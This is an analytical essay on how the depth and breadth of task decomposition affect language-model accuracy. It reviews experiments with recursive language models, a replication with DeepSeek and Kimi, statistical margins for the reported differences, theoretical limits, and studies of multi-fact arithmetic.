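The research organisation Ought (2020) measured accuracy by depth in an experiment where people did the work at every node. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims that had their own quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

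The system classified 55 percent of claims correctly (28 of 51) at depth 0, with the claim alone; 65 percent (33 of 51) at depth 1, with quotations; and 69 percent (34 of 49) at depth 2, with subclaims and quotations. Ought says the results don't show whether accuracy really differs between depths 1 and 2. The researchers chose the pass marks separately for each depth, after seeing the judgements. At depth 2, three different settings gave accuracies of 55, 59 and 67 percent.

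The rise from depth 0 to depth 1 is unsurprising because the judges at depth 0 had no evidence. Judges in these trees see more of the review when there are extra levels, unlike in a summary tree, where each level removes some of the source.

The judges still had trouble when a step lacked context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but that was hard to show in a short quotation. The judges had only a fragment that favoured the wrong reading, as did the model that mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal.

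## Letting a language model call itself to greater depths

In Ought's experiment, an expert wrote each tree in advance. A recursive language model builds its own tree as it works, and researchers can give it the same questions with different limits on the number of levels.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced recursive language models, wanted a way to handle texts too long for a model to read at once. Their system works in a loop:

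1. A program stores the whole text as a variable in a Python programming environment and gives the model a short description, such as the text's length and its first few words.
2. The model writes code to examine the text, for instance by searching for a keyword.
3. The program runs the code and shows the model the beginning of whatever the code printed.
4. The model writes more code, which can cut the text into pieces, call a language model on each piece and store the answers in new variables.
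5. The model repeats these steps until it has an answer. It then writes the answer out or names the variable that holds it.

The first model therefore never has to read the whole text, or even all the subanswers. In one example, the question was who won the beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew, and the text was 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 guessed which stews and towns might fit and searched for their names. It found a promising article and called another model, which read the article and named Maria Dalmacio. GPT-5 made two more calls to check the details and correctly gave her name as the answer, at a total cost of 8 cents.

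The maximum recursion depth controls what the code can call. With a limit of 0, it can't call a model at all. With a limit of 1, it can call plain models, which answer directly. With a limit of 2, it can also start a second recursive model, which has its own environment and its own part of the text and can call plain models from its code. A limit of 3 adds another level of recursive models.

### Scores at maximum depths 0 to 3

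Zhang and colleagues varied the limit on four benchmarks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large codebases, and BrowseComp-Plus has multi-hop questions about 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model classifies about 3,000 short questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a place or a number, and then compares how common the kinds are. OOLONG-Pairs uses similar data, but the model has to list every pair of users whose questions meet a condition. Both missing and wrong pairs lower the score.

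| Model | Maximum depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | plain model | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | plain model | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
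| Qwen3-Coder | 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The environment alone accounted for most of the improvement on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, where many of the texts were too long for the plain models. Calls mattered more on OOLONG, because ordinary code can't determine what a question is about. Without calls, Qwen had to rely on keywords.

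GPT-5's average score over the four benchmarks rose from 56 at depth 0 to 71 at depth 3, while Qwen's fell from 43 to 41. GPT-5 improved on OOLONG-Pairs with each added level, but its CodeQA score peaked at depth 2. Qwen got steadily worse on CodeQA but gained 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus between depths 1 and 2.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen's weaker results at greater depths to syntax errors. Qwen often writes code that doesn't run, even when it eventually reaches the right answer. With a depth limit of 1, only the root model writes code, but with higher limits the models it calls can write code too. Suppose each model that writes code has an independent 10 percent chance of failing. If only the root model writes code, there is a 90 percent chance of avoiding such a failure. If five of the models it calls must also write working code, the chance that all six succeed is 53 percent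 (0.9⁶).

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers counted syntax errors in runs with a limit of 1, so the counts don't show errors spreading through deeper levels. Syntax errors also can't explain Qwen's gain on BrowseComp-Plus. That benchmark has the longest texts, at 6 to 11 million tokens, and a plain model can read only a small part of one in a single call. A called model with its own environment can search a much larger part, and that benefit may outweigh the extra errors.

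Qwen also made mistakes unrelated to syntax. On one OOLONG-Pairs question, it called models to label nearly 800 short questions and found 131 users who met the condition. Its code then built the list of pairs, which was ready to return. Instead of returning it, Qwen kept checking, repeated the labelling five times, and finally wrote a new answer, which was wrong. The root model thus lost the useful work done at the leaves, and every additional recursive model can lose finished work in the same way.

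Some of these failures may come from a lack of relevant training. When Zhang and colleagues collected runs from Qwen3-Coder to train a smaller model, they found that 16 percent of the turns misused the command for giving a final answer. After they corrected common mistakes of this kind, training the smaller model on 1,000 examples raised its scores by a median of 28 percent.

The comparison between depths doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of depth. In the GPT-5 system, GPT-5 worked only at the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls, so higher limits let a weaker model plan more of the work. The instructions also changed between depths 1 and 2, because they had to explain the second kind of call. From depth 2 to depth 3, when only the limit changed, GPT-5's score fell 8 points on CodeQA and rose 10.5 on OOLONG-Pairs, while Qwen's fell 10 on CodeQA and rose 6 on OOLONG.

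### A repeat with DeepSeek and Kimi

Wang ran a similar experiment in 2026 with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found lower OOLONG scores at depth 2 than at depth 1 for both. Wang also used S-NIAH, a simpler test in which the model has to find one item hidden in a long, unrelated text:

| Model | Benchmark | Plain model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
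| Kimi K2 | OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2 | S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink". In one depth-2 run, DeepSeek had to find the "special magic numbers" in a text, but answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28 and so on), which came from its training. In another, it spent 12 minutes writing a step-by-step derivation instead of giving an answer in the required format. The average time for an S-NIAH question rose from 3.6 seconds for plain DeepSeek to 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 at depth 2.

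Some of the failures had causes other than depth. Kimi returned a line of code instead of an answer at both depth 1 and depth 2. The plain DeepSeek model scored zero on OOLONG because of its answer format. It found the answers but put them inside long explanations, so the rise from 0 to 42.1 exaggerates how much recursion helped it. Wang's OOLONG texts had at most 65,536 tokens, half the length of those in the original experiment, so a model like Kimi that could read them directly had less to gain from splitting them.

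### How uncertain the differences are

Many of these differences are small for the number of questions. If a system gets a share p₁ of n questions right at one depth and p₂ at another, a rough 95 percent margin for the difference is

1.96 × √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ).

For DeepSeek's fall on OOLONG, with n = 20, this gives a margin of 30 points on either side of a difference of 8. The true effect of going from depth 1 to depth 2 could therefore be a large loss or a substantial gain. The table applies the same formula to other changes, assuming 50 questions for CodeQA because all its scores are multiples of 2 percent:

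| Comparison | Questions | Change in score | Rough margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus, depth 1 to 2 | 150 | +23 | ±11 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA, depth 0 to 3 | 50 | −22 | ±19 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG, depth 1 to 2 | 50 | −22 | ±18 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA, depth 2 to 3 | 50 | −8 | ±19 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs, depth 0 to 3 | 20 | +32 | ±29 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs, depth 2 to 3 | 20 | +10.5 | ±28 |
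| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG, depth 1 to 2 | 20 | −8 | ±30 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG, depth 1 to 2 | 20 | −5 | ±31 |

These margins are probably somewhat too wide. The formula treats the two scores as coming from different questions, when in fact each system answered the same ones at every depth. It also treats every answer as simply right or wrong, but both OOLONG benchmarks give partial credit, which makes scores vary less. (Wang's paper describes a linear penalty for wrong counts, which would allow only multiples of 1.25 percent. A score of 42.1 instead fits a rule that gives 0.75^k for a count that is off by k, with eight right answers and one that is off by three.)

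GPT-5 scored highest on CodeQA at depth 2, but this could easily be luck, even taking into account that the same questions were used at each depth. Its scores correspond to 33 right answers at depth 2 and 29 at depth 3. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if only four answers changed, all from right to wrong. Even then, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, as with four coin tosses.

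The best-supported effect of depth is Qwen's gain on BrowseComp-Plus, though Qwen is the model whose average score fell. Qwen's losses on CodeQA and OOLONG and GPT-5's overall gain on OOLONG-Pairs are barely outside their margins. Two models, four benchmarks and four depths give 48 comparisons between depths, so chance alone would put two or three outside their margins.

Wang considers the effects large enough for the conclusions to hold despite the small samples. That is reasonable for the running times, and perhaps for DeepSeek's fall on S-NIAH from 100 percent as a plain model to 70 percent at depth 2, but not for the OOLONG comparison between depths 1 and 2. An experiment that used different questions at each depth would need about 500 questions per depth to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall from 42 to 34 percent. Still, Wang's conclusion about OOLONG has some support,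 because Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi all scored lower at depth 2 than at depth 1, although GPT-5 did not.

### The depth that systems actually use

A system with a depth limit of 3 may not go three levels down. When the limit is above 1, the instructions from Zhang and colleagues let the model choose between a plain call, described as fast and cheap, and a slower call to another recursive model. GPT-5's average cost per question suggests that it seldom used the full depth. When the limit rose from 1 to 3, the cost rose only from 11 to 15 cents on CodeQA and from 43 to 51 cents on OOLONG, and it fell from 99 to 51 cents on BrowseComp-Plus. Many runs under different limits may therefore have built nearly the same tree, which would hide part of any effect of depth.

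*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) reports how deep a recursive system called DOLORES went in 14,148 runs. The deepest level in a run was 2.9 on average, and only 12 runs went beyond 10, so a depth limit of 10 would have affected almost none of them. A limit of 2 would have cut many runs short.

Other systems add levels only when they seem necessary. *ADaPT* (2023) first tries to do a task directly and splits it only if that fails. On simulated household tasks, online shopping and a crafting game, its success rate rose as the depth limit increased from 1 (no splitting) to 2 and then 3. Splitting only failed tasks avoids breaking up work the model could already do. But a higher limit also gives the model more attempts, which may explain some of the gain.

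Some tasks need a minimum depth. In *ReCAP* (2025), a model had to make a cheeseburger with lettuce and tomato in a simulated kitchen, which takes a long series of single actions. Limiting the model to two or three levels significantly lowered its success rate, because it had to choose actions for subtasks that were still too broad. This result comes from one task, chosen for its length.

With a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extra depth did not help. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) compared depth limits of 1, 2 and 3 on research reports and everyday assistant tasks. Letting agents start further agents tended to lower scores and use more tokens. The result may differ from the cheeseburger task because a capable agent can already do most parts of a report directly, so another level mainly adds hand-offs.

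Designers are therefore trying to improve how agents decide to delegate instead of setting a fixed depth. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), the default depth limit is 3, but an agent starts other agents only when its part of the work is complex enough. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains models to decide when to delegate, what to ask and how to combine the results.

### Long chains with one level of calls

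Maximum recursion depth also differs from the depth of the problem. A model can use one call to find out who wrote a book, then put the author's name into a second call to find their birth year. The second answer depends on the first, but the same model makes both calls, so the system needs a maximum depth of only 1. The model could also work through a chain of 20 dependent steps this way, without any called model making calls of its own.

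Zhang and colleagues tested this arrangement on LongCoT-mini, part of the LongCoT benchmark of interdependent subproblems. They used GPT-5.2 with a maximum depth of 1, and tried it with and without hints about how to split the problems:

| System | Logic | Chess | Chemistry | Computer science | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 53.6 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 26.0 | 38.7 |
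| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 19.1 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 37.0 | 28.6 |
| Recursive system | 86.7 | 93.0 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 50.6 |
| Recursive system, with hints | 99.0 | 99.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 32.0 | 65.6 |

The hints told the root model to turn the problem into a graph of subproblems, pass each subproblem to another model once the answers it depended on were ready, and do no mathematics itself. They also told it to check every answer before using it, for example by asking for a second opinion.

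Without hints, the recursive system scored 12 points higher than the plain model overall. It did much better in logic and chess but much worse in mathematics and computer science. With hints, it recovered those losses, though the plain model with hints still had the best mathematics score. The hints called for checking as well as splitting, so it's unclear which contributed more to the improvement. No version had the programming environment without recursive calls, so some of the gains in logic and chess may come from running code.

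### Problems that require deep recursion

In theory, deeper recursion allows a system to solve problems that shallow recursion can't. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves this for a simple design in which a call gives a subtask a fresh context (the text that the model can see at one time). When the subtask is finished, the system discards the working and passes only the answer back. Let S be the length of the longest context, which must at least have room for the original question. What the system can solve then depends on the number of levels:

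| Levels of calls | What the system can solve | If S is a polynomial in the question's length |
|---|---|---|
| None | problems that take about S steps, and none that need much more than S² | P |
| A fixed number | all problems that need memory proportional to S | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | all problems that take up to 2^O(S) steps | EXPTIME |

The last column lists the standard classes of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (P), polynomial memory (PSPACE) and exponential time (EXPTIME). Computer scientists widely believe that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

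With a fixed number of levels, the contexts together hold only a fixed multiple of S, so the system has no more working memory than one that keeps summarising its notes in a single context. With unlimited levels, the system can store a huge number of unfinished contexts while the model works on one at a time.

One proof uses this to simulate an ordinary computer. To work out what a memory cell holds after step t, the model calls itself to find what that cell and its neighbours held after step t − 1, and so on back to the start. Each context needs only the original question, the step number and the position of the cell. A step number up to a million fits in 20 binary digits, but the chain of waiting contexts may be a million levels deep.

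The total work can also be enormous. If each question leads to three more and the system doesn't store earlier answers, going back 20 steps takes about 3.5 billion calls at the lowest level. The theorem also assumes that every step is correct, so it gives no reason to expect a real system to become more accurate when its limit rises from 1 to 3. All the limits Zhang and colleagues tested fall in the table's middle row or above it.

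The same paper includes an experiment on whether a player can force a win at Go on a 4 × 4 board. The researchers trained three copies of a small transformer on the same searches through possible moves. One wrote the whole search in a single context, another could erase finished work from its context, and the third made recursive calls:

| Measure | Single context | With erasing | Recursive calls |
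|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right answer with a valid search | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Exact search reproduced, longer than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The three methods were almost equally good when judged by root accuracy alone. They differed more when the answer also had to rest on a valid search, and much more on searches longer than those in training. Separate contexts may help because mistakes in one branch's working never enter another branch's context. A branch can still pass a wrong answer upward, though, and a score of 38.5 percent is far from reliable.

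The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve logic puzzles by trying one assumption per call and backtracking when it led to a contradiction. The model got 98 percent of easy puzzles right and 95 percent of medium ones, but only 64 percent of hard ones. It had not trained on hard puzzles, and guessing gets 50 percent of them right. GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt scored 70 percent on easy puzzles, 55 on medium and 49 on hard. Because only the Qwen model had trained on such puzzles, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion.

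Very large decompositions can give a right answer if a reliable check catches every wrong step. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups (structures that describe symmetry). The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote it in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, counts 2.05 million separate definitions and results. Such proofs are also deep. *FormaTheoria* (Testa, 2026) describes an earlier project that covered part of the classification, and *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*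 (韩, 2026) reports that its longest chain of dependent statements had 458 levels. Without checks, a 90 percent chance of getting 2.05 million independent steps right would require an error rate of about one in 19 million per step. The agents could be far less reliable than that, because Lean rejects a faulty proof and an agent has to replace it before anything else can depend on it. The work also identified 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof, including a problem in the argument for one major theorem, which the Lean version proves differently.

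## Breadth: combining many subanswers at one node

A node with more subquestions is more likely to give a wrong answer because more subanswers have to be right and combining them takes more work. To add two cost estimates for a transit design, a person needs two good figures and one correct addition. With 64 estimates, a mistake in any of them makes the total wrong, and the person may also skip a figure or forget a carry.

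Neither the independence baseline nor the limit for width that Dziri and colleagues proved accounts for the extra work of combining.

How much a wrong subanswer matters depends on what the node does with it. In OOLONG, a model labels about 3,000 short questions by kind. If it gets 95 percent of the labels right, the chance that all 3,000 are right is almost zero. But if the final question is which of two kinds is more common, the 150 or so wrong labels will rarely change the answer unless the two are nearly tied. An exact count is more sensitive to errors. If there are six kinds with 500 questions each and the errors spread evenly, each kind loses about 25 questions to wrong labels and gains about 25 from the others. These losses and gains mostly cancel, but the count will still typically be off by five or six.

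### Adding facts from memory

Greenblatt measured how many dependent lookups a model can do without written steps, and also tested lookups that don't depend on each other. The models had to recall several numbers and immediately give their sum. One question was the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The AI researcher Leo Gao had suggested in January 2023 that models would continue to struggle with questions like this.

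Greenblatt then built a larger set of such questions, and a second set with one more step, in which the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum:

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Element whose atomic number is the sum of two facts | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7 percent of a similar set of facts when asked for one at a time. Going from one fact to two therefore lowered its accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and the dependent step at the end lowered it by another 78. Gemini's accuracy fell 53 points at that step. Harder addition can't explain the drop, because no known element has an atomic number above 118, so the sums in the second set are small.

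Two facts in parallel were also easier than two in sequence. Gemini correctly answered 60 percent of Greenblatt's two-hop questions and 89 percent of the two-fact sums. Greenblatt also tested sums of up to ten facts, and models still did better on these than on chains with the same number of lookups, but by less than Greenblatt had expected.

Scores fell quickly as the sums got longer. If each fact added the same independent risk of error, Gemini's 89 percent on two-fact sums would imply about 75 percent on five-fact sums. Greenblatt had roughly guessed that models would get 50 percent of the five-fact sums right, but they did worse. The longer sums did not use exactly the same mix of facts, so harder facts may explain some of the shortfall. Still, a model that knows nearly all the facts separately but fails most of the five-fact sums must be losing accuracy when it recalls the facts together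 or adds them up.

Gemini's wrong totals were often close. With six facts, where the median total was 288, 75 percent of its answers were within 10 of the right total. The numbers in such a sum average about 48, so most of those answers can't have left out a number of typical size. But its totals tended to be too low, especially with three or four facts, and Greenblatt suspects that the model sometimes skips a fact. A total that is off by 10 may be good enough for a budget, but it is useless if the next node has to look something up by that number.

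Extra text in the prompt helped, as it did with chains. Repeating the question five times raised Opus 4.5's score on two-fact sums from 64.7 to 84.7 percent when it had no solved examples to follow. Filler tokens raised Gemini's score on two-fact sums only from 86.7 to 89.0 percent, but they helped substantially with longer sums. This makes sense for parallel lookups, because a model can work on different facts at different positions in the text.

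### Why longer sums are harder

A model writes a total from left to right, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it hasn't reached. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) that models look only one column ahead. They found that this works fairly well when adding two numbers but fails for more.

To write the first digit of 147 + 255, a model must determine whether the tens column carries. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do, and a model that uses only the next column can't determine that. Here the units do carry, and the total is 402. With two numbers and random digits, this ambiguity occurs one time in ten, when the next column adds up to exactly 9.

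With m numbers, the lower columns can send up a carry of anything from 0 to m − 1. For up to ten numbers, the chance that one column of lookahead leaves the carry unsettled is then

(m − 1)/10,

which is 20 percent for three numbers, 40 percent for five and 90 percent for ten. Each extra number therefore makes the combining step less reliable even if the model has recalled every number correctly. This calculation assumes that the model follows the one-column rule throughout, and a model that writes out its working can add the columns in the usual order and avoid the problem.

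The length of each subanswer matters too. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models added two numbers much less accurately as the numbers got longer, and that misaligned digits were one main cause. A node that combines two long subanswers may therefore be less reliable than one that combines several short ones.

### One item, every item or every pair

When the subanswers come from a long text, the amount of combining depends on the question as well as the text. Zhang and colleagues compared three tasks on texts from about 8,000 to a million tokens, which is a 128-fold increase:

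| Task | What the answer depends on | Growth in relevant material over the full range |
|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | one item | none |
| OOLONG | nearly every item | about 128 times |
| OOLONG-Pairs | nearly every pair of items | about 16,000 times |

GPT-5 on its own continued to do well at finding one item as the text grew. Its scores began to fall at shorter lengths on OOLONG, and at still shorter lengths on OOLONG-Pairs. It can read at most 272,000 tokens, so the longest texts did not fit.

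The recursive system with a maximum depth of 1 lost accuracy more slowly than GPT-5 alone as texts got longer, and it scored higher at every length above about 16,000 tokens. It raised GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 56.0 on OOLONG texts of 131,000 tokens, and from 0.1 to 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs texts of 32,000 tokens.

The texts for the pairs task were a quarter as long, so input length can't explain why GPT-5 did so badly, but answer length may explain part of it. In the Qwen run that found 131 users who met a condition, the list of all possible pairs among them would have 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 entries. A model that answers directly has to write out each one, while code can build the list with a short loop. The task therefore tests whether a model can produce long output as well as whether it can combine items.

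Pairs also magnify mistakes made lower in the tree, because a pair is right only if both its members are. Suppose a system finds 76 percent of the users who meet the condition, and 76 percent of the users it lists do meet it. For pairs, both figures fall to 58 percent (0.76²), and so does the score, which balances the two. So a system can score 58 even if its code combines the labels perfectly.

Other ways of handling long texts did worse as the answer depended on more of the material. One agent repeatedly summarised what it had read to make room for more. It scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer depends on a few documents out of 1,000, but 46.0 on OOLONG and 0.1 on the pairs task. A summary can keep the few facts a multi-hop question needs, but not thousands of items that might each form part of a pair. Another agent could run code and call models but had the whole text in its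 own context. It scored 40.0 on OOLONG and 28.4 on the pairs task.

Smaller leaves are easier to label but produce more answers to combine. Qwen3-Coder tended to make them too small. It tried to call a model on everything, making thousands of calls for basic tasks, until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions. On OOLONG, it used calls to label the text line by line. This takes many calls but makes the root's job easy, since code can count any number of labels without error.

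### Varying breadth and depth separately

In most of these experiments, a wider problem is also a longer one, or it differs in some other way. Patil and colleagues, whose wide sums and chains showed accuracy collapsing at different sizes, tried to vary one feature of an arithmetic problem at a time. Besides those two tests, they varied the levels of nesting and the number of operations inside each of two branches. The results for the seven models were:

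| What grew | Size at which models still got everything right | Size at which accuracy was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Products to add together | 12 | 30 |
| Dependent steps in a chain | 4, for most models | 12 |
| Levels of nesting | 4 | 7, for all but one model |
| Operations inside each of two branches | 2 | 12, for nearly all models |

The models' scores differed more on nested problems than on wide sums. At five levels of nesting, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell to 67 percent. At six, only GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B got any problems right. At seven, only Qwen3 did, and its score fell from 67 percent there to 17 percent at eight.

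For the same number of operations, breadth reduced accuracy much less than depth did. A sum of 12 products takes 12 multiplications and 11 additions, and all seven models got these 23 operations right, but few could solve a chain of eight operations. Llama 3 8B did as well as the largest model on 12 parallel products, but scored only 17 percent on problems with two branches of three operations each.

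The researchers explain the effect of nesting differently. They argue that an expression with d levels requires a model to hold 2^d partial results at once, which would be 64 at six levels. That is true of a full binary tree, but their problems have only one nested part at each level. An example is

3 + 7 × (6 + 5 × (2 + 5 × (3 + 3 × 4))).

Working from the inside out gives 12, 15, 75, 77, 385, 391, 2,737 and 2,740. (The paper gives this as an example of six levels, but by its own definition there are eight.) Each result goes into the next operation, so the solver has to hold only one at a time. The nesting test is therefore another test of chains, and its results provide little evidence about trees that are both deep and wide.

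The chains may have been harder partly because their later steps used larger numbers. Values in the chains could reach 500,000, while the products in the wide sums were at most 81. The marking also accepted any answer within 0.5 percent of the correct one. A wide sum of 900 would pass with an error of 4, so a small mistake in one product might not count.

The paper describes 50 problems per level, but there were probably far fewer. Scores of 17 and 67 percent are impossible with 50 problems but match one and four right answers out of six. On the chains, scores of 25 and 50 percent match one and two out of four. Fifty problems would give about six per level if spread over eight levels of nesting, and about four per length if spread over 12 chain lengths, so 50 may be the total for each test. If so, a perfect score at one level is weak evidence, because a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent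 would get four out of four 41 percent of the time. The evidence that accuracy collapses on wide sums is stronger, because all seven models scored zero at every width from 30 products to 200.

Two further tests from the same study measure combining more directly. In one, the models added a list of one-digit numbers, with no products to work out. All seven models stayed above 67 percent accuracy with up to 26 numbers, and accuracy collapsed only beyond about 100. The limit of 20 to 30 products in the wide sums therefore can't be a general limit on how many values a model can combine. The models probably made some of their errors there while working out the products.

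In the other test, the models added copies of the same number, as in 7 + 7 + 7. Llama 3 8B failed from 25 copies onwards, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy stayed above 50 percent up to 60 copies. Claude 3.5 Haiku was right every time, even with 300 copies, because it counted them and multiplied. The right method can make it easy to combine many subanswers, if the subanswers allow that method.

All these results come from models that were already old by 2026, so the exact limits are out of date. But the difference between a long chain and a wide sum also appears in Greenblatt's results with newer models.

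### A tree with 64 leaves

Suppose a job has 64 leaves. A designer could send all 64 answers straight to the root, or combine them in groups over several levels. If every node has an accuracy of 0.99, including the nodes that combine, the independence baseline gives:

| Subanswers per node | Levels | Combining nodes | All nodes | Root accuracy | Accuracy a 64-way node needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
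| 64 | 1 | 1 | 65 | 0.52 | – |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 73 | 0.48 | 91% |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 85 | 0.43 | 81% |
| 2 | 6 | 63 | 127 | 0.28 | 53% |

In the last column, a node combining 64 answers need not be as reliable as one combining two. All the trees have the same leaves, so only the combining nodes affect the comparison. The binary tree has 63 of them, and the probability that all are right is 0.99^63 = 0.53. The flat tree is therefore more accurate if its single 64-way step is right more than about 53 percent of the time. That step would have to be much more reliable to beat the tree of eights, which has only nine combining nodes.

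A fairer comparison would let the accuracy of a combining node depend on its breadth. If a node that combines b answers has accuracy j(b), a tree that brings together 64 answers has

root accuracy = 0.99^64 × j(b)^(63/(b − 1)).

Now suppose that combining b answers amounts to b − 1 small steps, like adding one more number to a total, and that each small step is right 99 percent of the time. Then j(b) = 0.99^(b − 1), and b cancels out of the root accuracy. Every tree in the table has a root accuracy of 0.28, because each takes 63 small steps however they are grouped. Flat trees are more accurate than deep ones if a large combination is more reliable than the small steps it replaces, and less accurate if it is less reliable.

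A model that has to answer without written steps appears to be less reliable when it combines many facts at once. Gemini scored 89 percent on two facts. If each further addition were equally reliable, it would score 63 percent on five (0.89⁴), but models scored below 50 percent. Small groups are therefore better, but a binary tree for this job, with 63 additions at 89 percent each, would still succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts.

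Patil and colleagues tested models that could write out their steps, and the best tree shape for these models depends on which test is the better guide. The sums of products clearly favor two levels of eight. All seven models got everything right with eight products but scored zero with 60, far below the 53 percent that the flat tree needs. The lists of one-digit numbers are closer to what the top node of a decomposition tree does, because the leaves have already done their own work and the top node only has to combine the results. On those lists, all the models did fairly well with 26 numbers and all failed beyond about a hundred, and 64 falls between the two.

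Models that reason at length are well above the threshold for simple sums. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could add up a list of 2,176 values with at least 80 percent accuracy. At the same error rate per value, it would get a list of 64 right about 99 percent of the time. A program adds 64 numbers without error. In both cases the flat tree is at least as good as any other, and most of the remaining error comes from the leaves. Even with perfect combining, 64 leaves with an accuracy of 0.99 each limit root accuracy to 0.53. Raising leaf accuracy to 0.999 would lift GPT-5's flat tree from 0.52 to 0.93, far more than any change of shape could.

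But sums are unusually easy to combine. Combining subanswers at the root of the transit tree requires weighing usefulness against cost, and merging chapter summaries requires deciding what matters to the whole book. For such nodes, j(b) is much less certain. The number of pieces made little difference to the coherence of Claude 2's merged book summaries. By Rong He's formula, the flat tree should omit less, provided that a node with 64 reports picks out the important ones at least as well as the formula assumes.
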